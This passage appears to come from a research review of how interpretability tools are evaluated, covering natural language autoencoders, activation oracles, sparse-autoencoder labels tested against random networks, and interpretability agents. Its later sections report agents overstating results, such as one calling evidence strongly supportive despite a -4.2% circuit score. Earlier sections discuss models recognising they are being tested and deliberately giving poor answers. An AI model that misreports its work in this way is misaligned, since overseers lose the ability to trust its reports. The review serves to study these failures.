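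True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them from a description harmed the reconstruction more. The effect of deletion was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read NLA descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur. This is sensible for claims about the text, but the tests did not cover claims about the target's reasoning. A verbalizer with a strong prior could also repeat the same mistake at every token.

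Longer training did not reduce confabulation in two studies, even though true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that it rose. They trained NLAs for three open models and used another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to compare each claim with the source text. As the FVE improved, the judge got better at answering questions about the text from the descriptions, but the descriptions also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims.

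These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the target models, judges and definitions differ. An unsupported claim may also be harmless or even correct, but some are clearly wrong. For example, a source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and an NLA description called him Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell. "Ellzell" sounds somewhat like "Grizzell", so even this false claim may have helped the reconstructor.

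Lek and colleagues also identify a mathematical limit on what reconstruction can reward. NLA training rescales every activation to length 1. If μ(z) is the average of all the activations that lead to the description z, then the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for that description is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

A description helps reconstruction only if it changes the average of the possible activations. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The four directions average to zero, so the best possible error without a description is 2. A true description that says "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

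The alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and gives the reconstructor both the noisy version and the description. A description that narrows the answer to left or right is now useful, because the noisy activation often shows which of the two is closer. The table compares this method with ordinary training.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, ordinary NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, Flow-NLA |
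|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims with little change in accuracy, so the reward used in ordinary training is partly the cause of the high rate of such claims. Most of Flow-NLA's claims were still unsupported, however, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward does not require the wording to be true either.

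Another option is to reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Opus 4.8 check descriptions against the text and added its score to the reward. Using this reward throughout training reduced false claims, mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at both Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA with the truth reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". The second description is less likely to be false but gives an auditor less information. When the researchers used the truth reward only for the last 50 steps, accuracy improved substantially and vagueness rose only a little.

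The judge can check claims about the text and what might come next, but its instructions give no credit or penalty for claims about the target's inner state, which is where auditors most need help. The reward could make a description more accurate about Cornell but no more accurate about whether the target is trying to deceive someone. This remedy also gives a Claude model another chance to influence what the verbalizer writes.

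Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction does not always make an NLA more useful. Results on all their tests improved in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the target had solved a mathematics problem.

### Evidence that the descriptions follow the target

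Anthropic's evidence for NLAs includes more than the FVE. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had already planned the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

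The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The successes also have a simpler explanation than an altered plan: adding the word "mouse" to the activation might make Claude more likely to write about mice whatever it had planned. To address this, the researchers ran another test. They told Claude that even numbers would earn a reward and asked it for an odd number, and it nearly always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, Claude gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

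The second test is better evidence that the description captured something that affects Claude's choices. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added difference may work like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment would then show that the activation influences the choice, but not whether it represents a belief, a task instruction or a tendency to give a certain answer. These edits also test only the few claims the researchers changed, and most of a description's details could be wrong without affecting the result.

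Independent records can provide a stronger check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples. The NLA's prior might explain one mention of Russian, but across five conversations in five languages, its descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

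Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports signs of it in 16% of tests for destructive coding, 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements moved in the expected direction. The measurements rose when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they pushed the other way. They also fell or stayed the same when the test prompts were made more realistic, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

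These comparisons use the same verbalizer throughout, so a constant tendency to write about evaluations cannot explain the changes. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing only artificial wording or a benchmark's format, rather than a belief, would change in the same way. A verbalizer might describe that activation as suspicion of a test because it learned to write in such terms from Claude's summaries.

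The percentages are much less reliable than the comparisons. A transcript counts as aware if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens has a description that mentions an evaluation. If one description in 1,000 mentioned an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, and if five in 1,000 did, 22% would. A small bias in the verbalizer from its warm start could therefore produce a large percentage, particularly if it appeared only in text that resembles a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against reading the figures as the model's degree of belief.

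Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, either from the text or from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations. Qwen was usually more accurate with the descriptions, a stronger result than on the earlier tasks where verbalizers failed to beat a model with the text. This suggests that the activations contain information that Qwen does not readily report. But the verbalizer may have supplied part of the inference, since a Claude model wrote its warm-start descriptions too. Claude Opus 4.8 was more accurate from the text than Qwen was with either input.

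### How a question can lead an activation oracle

An NLA always receives the same general instruction, whereas an activation oracle answers a specific question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an oracle can build a confabulation around that question. If an auditor asks whether the target represents the user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without reading the activation. An NLA that mentions Russian provides better evidence because the auditor did not suggest the topic, although the NLA's warm start may still favour some topics.

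The researchers trained several NLA verbalizers to answer questions as oracles, and found that simple changes to a question's wording shifted their scores by about 10 percentage points. One test measured whether an oracle can tell that a model has deliberately given a poor answer, and its wordings included "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" In one case, about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles were trained on only a narrow set of questions, so other oracles may be less sensitive to wording.

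In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found a larger effect with a public oracle for Qwen3 8B. Qwen, the target model, had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 answers. Jo gave the oracle activations from 16 of these answers, taken from the point where Qwen was already stating its recommendation, and changed only the question put to the oracle.

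| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

An auditor who had asked only the first question might have concluded that the activations did not contain the answer. The third question produced better results, but it also listed the possible answers. To test how the oracle answers without relevant evidence, Jo asked the same question about activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic. The oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases, so "drive" is weak evidence about the target, and "walk" seems more informative.

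Jo then used activations from just before Qwen gave its recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 cases in which Qwen went on to recommend walking, but also for 5 of the 6 in which it recommended driving. Jo tentatively interprets this as Qwen leaning towards walking at first and sometimes changing its answer late in its reasoning. But the oracle is itself a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3 8B, so it might instead recover the car-wash question from the activations and answer it as Qwen usually does. The unrelated prompts can't rule this out, because none of them mentioned a car wash.

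An auditor cannot tell from the answer alone which of these happened, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracle answers come with no indication of certainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tried to improve training with text written by the target, better conversations and activations from more layers, but describes the gains in capability as marginal.

The two-step method of Zhao and colleagues avoids leading the verbalizer, because only the model that answers from the reconstructed text receives the question. The researchers reward reconstructions that preserve the main idea, the details and the exact names and numbers. On summaries of medical cases, a kind of text absent from its training, this verbalizer produced invented patient names far less often than verbalizers trained to answer questions. The answering model can still add information from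 its own training, but an auditor can find these additions by comparing its answer with the reconstruction. The reward also made the reconstructions more repetitive. After four rounds of training on Llama 3.1 8B, 28% of them consisted largely of repeated phrases, compared with under 1% before.

### Concepts that an oracle learns to ignore

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports an experiment in which training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation made the oracle worse, though an auditor might do this hoping for better answers. The targets were again models with a secret word, this time copies of Qwen3 8B with secrets such as "leaf" or "moon". The researchers trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy and another on activations from the original model, using the same questions and answers for every oracle.

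| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The loss was mostly specific to the secret word. When one target had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on the "leaf" model was much less likely to name "leaf" than "moon", and the reverse was true of an oracle trained on the "moon" model. A simple classifier could still identify the secret word from the oracle's activations, so the information was still present. Removing the effects of oracle training from layers 18 to 23 made the oracle more likely to produce the word.

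Plausibly, the secret left a trace in all the activations the oracle trained on but never helped it answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The Carthage sentence disappeared in a similar way, because training discards whatever does not improve the reward. This is useful when the discarded material is an irrelevant sentence from Claude, but harmful when it is the fact an auditor wants to find.

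The figures come from five secret words and one base model, and the differences were smaller for targets trained to refuse all questions about their secret. Still, they show how much the interpreter's training affects the strength of the evidence from a negative result. Suppose an oracle never names a word that isn't the secret. Its failure to name "leaf" then cuts the odds that "leaf" is the secret to 6% of their earlier value if it was trained on the original model, but only to 65% if it was trained on the "leaf" model.

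## Tests of explanation scores against meaningless internals

A high explanation score means less if descriptions would often score high even when the target contained nothing to explain. Researchers can measure how often this happens with a null control, in which they remove the target's internals or make them meaningless and then run the usual method. If the scores stay high, they are poor evidence that a description captures something the target learned.

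### Describing random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran null controls on Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several versions of each model and trained SAEs on the residual stream of every version.

| Version | What the researchers did to the model |
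|---|---|
| Trained | Left it unchanged |
| Fully randomised | Replaced all the weights with random noise of the same average and spread |
| Randomised except embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token when it enters the model |
| Untrained | Used the original weights from before any training |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token fresh noise as its embedding every time it occurred |

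Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. The same model then scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing, the test based on marked words. A fuzzing score of 1 means the model always ranked correct markings above incorrect ones, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. Heap and colleagues also print a random sample of individual features, with scores from 0.63 to 0.99 for the trained model and from 0.39 to 0.57 for the control. The features from one randomised version include scores as low as 0.62 and as high as 0.97.

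A good score is therefore weak evidence that training produced a feature. As a hypothetical example, if 80% of features in trained models and 75% of those in random models passed some threshold, the odds that training produced a given feature would rise by only about 7% if it passed.

The control shows that scoring can detect some empty descriptions. The control's features follow no pattern at all, but Llama still described them fluently. It described one as "various tokens including articles, conjunctions, prepositions, nouns, and adjectives", and this description scored only 0.497.

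### What a random network preserves

A random network can have describable features because the same token always enters it as the same list of numbers, which the random layers scramble in much the same way each time. The word "record" therefore produces similar activations wherever it occurs, and an SAE can assign a direction to them. In the control, "record" enters as different noise each time, so its activations have no consistent pattern for the SAE to learn.

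Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model. Suppose an input x combines a few active features, whose strengths are listed in z, along directions given by the matrix D, with a little noise ε. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the new activations contain the same few active features. Real networks also include steps other than multiplication, but in simulations, small random networks still seemed to keep this structure and perhaps even add to it. The researchers leave open which of these effects explains their results in language models.

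One feature from a Pythia model with random layers was active almost only on the word "record". Llama's description, which scored 0.969, named the word and added that it often refers to a document, a collection of data or an achievement. The description is correct about the word, but the random layers had learned nothing about records, so the list of meanings most likely came from Llama's own knowledge of English.

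This description is true, but what it describes is unimportant. Descriptions can also fail by being false. Llama described another feature from the same randomised model as "references to physical body parts or objects held in the hand". All five snippets printed with it contain the word "hand", but in three of them the phrase is "on the other hand". The description still scored 0.917, probably because a scorer looking for body parts would pick out "hand" whatever the sentence meant. The scorer was the same model as the explainer and could use the explainer's mistaken association between "hand" and body parts to find the right word.

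Some descriptions got even the word wrong. Llama described one feature as the fragment "ol" and the description scored 0.926, although the printed snippets share "unted", in words such as "haunted" and "undaunted". A scorer that sees several snippets at once might notice that the same fragment is marked repeatedly and ignore the description, but the paper does not test this. The trained model has similar cases. A description of words starting with "Re" scored 0.961, although the snippets contain names such as Kreber and Krieger.

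### Where trained and random models differ

In the smallest Pythia model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Earlier research on single-layer transformers had also found that the scores separated trained networks from random ones. The gap narrowed as the Pythia models grew, so trained and random networks are hardest to tell apart in the larger models, where researchers most need automated descriptions.

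Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They measured this by its entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the feature's total activation that fall on each token. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had a group of features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that one description fitted activity on many different tokens.

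Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, since the control's meaningless features had high entropy too. But the difference supports the researchers' cautious reading that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but average scores cannot show it. Similarly, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, perhaps because a useful chess concept such as a fork does not correspond to one input symbol the way a language concept often corresponds to a word.

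*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested partly randomised autoencoders on a trained target model. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Because the activations came from a trained model, the small gap casts doubt on how much the autoencoder's training adds to the score.

### Turning the control into a statistical test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found points in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar checks, and proposes a test against random networks. A researcher makes B random versions of the target,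 applies the same method to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that do at least as well as the target) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random versions, the target has to score higher than all of them for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 1 ÷ 21 is about 0.048. If three of them scored at least as high as the target, p would be 4 ÷ 21, or about 0.19.

The paper applies the test to linear probes, using 100 random versions of the model each time. In one experiment, probes read the activations of BERT, an early language model, and predicted whether film reviews were positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

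A third experiment used Pythia-160M's representations of place names to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. The final layers clearly passed the test, but comparing them with guessing had made their contribution look much larger than it was.

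None of these experiments used a language model as the interpreter, but the test would work the same way with explanation scores. If a scorer inflates the scores of all descriptions equally, the comparison cancels the inflation out. A researcher would still need to correct for the number of features, because with 16,384 features and a threshold of 0.05, about 819 would pass even if training had produced none of them. Passing would also not prove that a feature's description is true, as the "Re" example shows.

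### How broad labels survive

Even when a feature is real, the choice of examples can make a wrong label seem correct. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that single neurons in BERT could appear to encode one simple concept while encoding something more complicated. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that many high-scoring machine-written explanations of neurons were also wrong. An explainer that receives only a feature's strongest examples can miss its weaker activity, and a scorer that tests the description on similar examples is unlikely to detect the omission.

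Broad labels can score well because of a different weakness in the tests. The random snippets usually have so little to do with the feature that almost any label on roughly the right subject can exclude them. One feature in Heap and colleagues' trained model seems to follow house numbers in European addresses, such as "Hallenbadweg 4". Llama described it as numbers used as identifiers, counters or reference values in formal documents, academic papers and technical texts. This label scored 0.957, even though it would include page numbers and footnotes.

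*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a test of a label from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature labels. The label described a feature as web development instructions, but the feature was not active on any of the texts the researchers generated to fit it. Their own explainer linked the feature to Dart, a programming language, and texts based on that description activated it strongly. The researchers chose this example to show the strengths of their method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

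In a hypothetical test of a similar feature, the scorer receives 100 snippets of Dart code, on which the feature is active, and 100 snippets on which it is inactive. In the easy test, the inactive snippets are random web text. In the hard test, they are code in other languages. Inactive snippets that closely resemble the active ones, as these do, are called hard negatives. Recall is the share of active snippets that fit the label, and precision is the share of snippets fitting the label that are active.

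| | "Computer code" | "Dart code" |
|---|---|---|
| Active snippets picked (of 100) | 99 | 90 |
| Random snippets picked (of 100) | 3 | 0 |
| Hard negatives picked (of 100) | 95 | 12 |
| Recall | 99% | 90% |
| Precision, easy test | 97% | 100% |
| Precision, hard test | 51% | 88% |
| Correct answers, easy test | 98% | 95% |
| Correct answers, hard test | 52% | 89% |

On the easy test, the scorer gets more answers right with the broad label, "computer code", than with the accurate one, because it fails to recognise Dart in some short snippets. Training or selecting an explainer on this score would therefore favour the broad label. On the hard test, the accurate label scores higher.

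Even the precision of 97% is misleading, because half of the test snippets activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues put the real share of text that activates an SAE feature below one in 10,000. If 100 in a million snippets of ordinary text activated the feature, the label "computer code" would pick out 99 of them along with about 30,000 others, a precision of 0.3%.

### Better counterexamples

A language model can write hard negatives, but EleutherAI warns that it may miss part of what a feature does. In a test of the label "stop", for example, it might include "don't stop" but leave out "won't stop". An interpreter with the wrong prior would probably miss the same alternatives in its tests as in its descriptions. EleutherAI instead proposes taking snippets that activate neighbouring features, which are those with the most similar directions in activation space. The target and its SAE then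 determine which cases count as close.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select sentences that do not activate a feature but resemble those that do, and use them as negative examples. They also changed the explainer to write each description in separate components, which suits features with more than one meaning, and to revise it repeatedly by exploring a tree of alternatives. They report that both changes to the explainer improved the descriptions and that the closer negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

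A label can pass even a demanding test of this kind and still fail to identify a feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features from two models that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and gave "plural nouns" to 101 features in 18 layers. According to their notes, some of these features were active in algebra, others in scientific text, and others in several languages. On average, a label narrowed the possibilities to about seven features.

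McCann proposes giving the scorer pairs of texts, one that activates the feature but not its neighbour and one that does the reverse. A label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. McCann did not try this on machine-written labels. People wrote the existing labels, so the problem is not limited to model interpreters. McCann expects it to be worse for models, which is plausible because a language model's prior favours common phrases.

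Broad labels can also make a feature seem more sophisticated than it is. Researchers have looked for "reasoning" features by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model reasons step by step. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* warns that these features may respond to simple words or a writing style that often accompanies reasoning. A fairer comparison would use text without reasoning that has the same words and style.

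The opposite mistake is to assume that a feature is active wherever its label fits. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how often features were active on new texts that resembled their strongest examples. Features were active less often in autoencoders with more features.

### Changing the explainer

If descriptions depend on the interpreter's prior, different explainers should sometimes give the same feature different labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that explainers often contradict one another, but do not measure how often. In an example from *SAEExplainer*, Neuronpedia labelled a feature as third-person singular verbs, while the researchers' explainer found only the word "Hates" in film titles.

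van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, replaced Google's Gemini Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the explainer and kept the rest of the method the same. In other runs they changed the random choice of snippets or the wording of the description. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that each feature kept its score whatever the researchers changed, and a value near 0 that the scores were no more alike than those of unrelated features. The table gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B, a larger open model, second.

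| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The random choice of snippets | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The choice of snippets affected simulation and detection scores much more than the choice of explainer did. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw of snippets overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. Anyone who publishes the highest-scoring descriptions is therefore partly selecting for snippets that happened to give high scores.

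Fuzzing scores changed even when the description was only reworded. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, although the measure is also low when features differ little from one another. The changes make any single feature's score less trustworthy, but they do not undermine Heap and colleagues' main comparison, which averages over many features, because average scores were fairly stable in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments.

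The descriptions stayed similar by two automatic measures of meaning, even when their scores changed considerably. This suggests that Gemini and GPT-4o-mini usually wrote about the same subject. But these measures may rate a broad label and a narrow one as nearly identical, so they cannot show how often explainers disagree about what matters.

Kim and colleagues treat agreement between explainers as a sign of reliability. Their system compares descriptions from three explainers, scores each description in three ways, and flags doubtful features for a person to inspect. They acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share a bias. For example, models that learned from much the same web text could all describe "hand" as a body part.

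### When the scorer resembles the explainer

A scorer may also give higher scores to descriptions from its own model family, because the two models make similar associations or use similar wording. Heap and colleagues used one Llama model as both explainer and scorer, and van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so neither experiment can separate this bias from the effect of better descriptions.

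Researchers could separate description quality from scorer bias by having two models describe the same features and having each model score both sets of descriptions. Suppose Gemini scores its own descriptions 5 points higher than GPT's, while GPT scores Gemini's descriptions 1 point higher than its own. The 1-point lead that appears in both sets of scores may reflect better descriptions, while the other 4 points depend on which model is scoring. The comparison would not show which model is biased, and it would miss any bias that both share.

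## Studies of interpretability agents: recalled findings and expected causes

A research agent can avoid some of these weaknesses by running a new experiment when the evidence fits several descriptions. But it may also recall the answer from its training, since language models train on published text, including interpretability findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent reproduce published findings, then examined how much of its success could have come from memory.

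### Six circuits with published explanations

An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier in the text. At each token, it assigns weights that add up to 1 across that token and all earlier ones, and it copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. A circuit is a set of heads and other components that together carry out one task.

The best-known circuit handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and other researchers explained how. Some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end. Researchers number heads by layer and position, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

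Haklay and colleagues collected six such analyses.

| Task | What the model has to predict | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-than | An end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | The last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
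| Coloured objects | The colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | The object in a particular box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 |

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It received 20 example prompts and the list of components in the circuit, and had to work out what each component does. In each round it analysed the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them. It could look up a head's attention weights, see which words the head's output makes more likely, or replace the head's activation with one from another prompt. Once it had settled on a description for every component, Claude grouped those with similar functions.

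The agent noticed that head 9.9 attended strongly to whichever person was not doing the giving. It then tried other verbs, swapped the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head identifies human recipients, which is close to the published account. It also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim that none of its experiments could support.

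GPT-5 judged the descriptions by matching each one to a published group. The agent came fairly close to the published answers but seldom matched them completely. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, did about as well. The agent's 6,382 tool calls, or 14.2 per component, produced no consistent gain.

The scoring may be too coarse to show a benefit from the extra work. The judge chooses among two to seven descriptions, so a more precise description doesn't raise the score. The greater-than task has only two, so a random choice would be right half the time. Claude may also have had a good idea of the answers from the start.

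### What Claude could recite

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, giving it one example sentence and no experimental results or web access. Claude listed the heads by number and function. The printed answer covers five of the six published groups, with all 16 of their heads placed correctly and two wrong ones added. In its preliminary notes, Claude wrote that the repeated name is the one to predict, which is the reverse of the task. Anyone who had derived the circuit from the task would be unlikely to make that mistake, so the head numbers almost certainly came from memory.

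Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms. One exception was the one-pass system's description of head 9.9 as a "name mover". An auditor reading the agent's hypotheses and experiments would have had little reason to suspect that Claude could already name the head's function.

Claude repeatedly said that it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it could still guess how one would work. It suggested that early heads link each object to its box and that late heads look back and copy the right object, which broadly agrees with the published account. It guessed that the copying happens in layers 8 to 11, but the published heads for this step are in layers 14 to 29. This error would not have mattered in the main experiment, because the researchers supplied the locations and asked only about the functions.

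GPT-5 also recalled the IOI circuit, though less accurately. It correctly named heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers but assigned the wrong function to two of the heads that detect repeated names. A judge's recall of the circuit could raise an agent's score. The agent's summary for head 9.9 begins with the head's number, so if GPT-5 received it in that form, it could have picked the right group from the number alone.

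Knowing the answer does not prove that Claude used it. Neither system reproduced the IOI circuit perfectly, although reciting it would have come very close. A conclusion that contradicts the agent's own results would be more suspicious. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe one in *The Story is Not the Science*, for which they checked the code and data behind 30 interpretability projects. An agent replicating the IOI study measured how much of the model's performance its circuit preserved. A good circuit should preserve most of it, but this one scored −4.2%, and the agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

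Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the published result. But agents also overstated their findings on open-ended questions, which had no known answer to remember. One claimed to have found an important circuit even though removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A general tendency to report success could therefore explain the IOI case too.

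### Adding noise to the results

To find out whether Claude relied on its memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted the experimental results for the IOI task. They shuffled the values in each result, for example by assigning a head's attention weights to the wrong words, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent receives the real results, and at α = 1 it receives only shuffled ones. If Claude were reciting the circuit regardless of the evidence, its accuracy should hardly change as α rises. Accuracy stayed nearly the same up to about α = 0.7, but beyond that it fell sharply for both the agent and the one-pass system. Further runs with different examples and shuffles gave similar results.

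The fall in accuracy rules out the simplest form of recitation. The steady accuracy at lower noise is harder to interpret, because Claude might have relied on memory or found the real pattern under the noise. The pattern could survive, for example, in a hypothetical head that gives 0.80 of its attention to the recipient and divides the rest equally among 14 other words. The table assumes a fresh shuffle for each prompt.

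| α | Recipient, one prompt | Word that receives the 0.80 by mistake, one prompt | Recipient, average over many prompts | Any other word position, average over many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

At α = 0.7, the strongest signal in any one prompt usually points to the wrong word. But the wrong word changes from prompt to prompt, while the recipient keeps getting extra attention. An agent that has read nothing about IOI could therefore still find the pattern by comparing ten prompts.

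An agent could also combine memory with evidence. If it already suspects that a head is a name mover, it needs less evidence to conclude that it is, just as interpreter A needed very little to conclude "legal language". Its accuracy would stay high under moderate noise and fall once the evidence disappeared or seemed to contradict what it remembered. Haklay and colleagues conclude only that memory alone cannot explain the results.

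The test cannot separate these possibilities because the real results and Claude's memory support the same answer. Researchers could make the two conflict by giving the agent clean results from a different head and labelling them as results from head 9.9. If the agent still described a name mover, the description would have come from memory. The shuffled biographies in PersonaQA separated a verbalizer's knowledge from the target's in much the same way. Repeating the noise test on a circuit that Claude does not know would also show how much noise it can tolerate without memory.

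### When the published label is doubtful

The published answers are interpretations too, and some of the agent's disagreements with them seem justified. One study of Pythia-160M labelled head 2.6 a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may behave more regularly on IOI sentences than on ordinary text, but the label is at least too simple.

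The entity-tracking study had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues tested them on 500 examples. Twenty-eight of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time. The word that another head's output favoured most was one of the wrong objects in 66% of cases. Such heads might still help as part of a group, but the shared label poorly describes what each does individually.

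Scoring an agent against these labels can therefore penalise it for being right. An agent that remembered "previous-token head" and ignored its own results would get credit for head 2.6, while one that reported the irregular pattern probably would not. The human experts had expectations too, and an agent that learned from their papers may repeat their mistakes.

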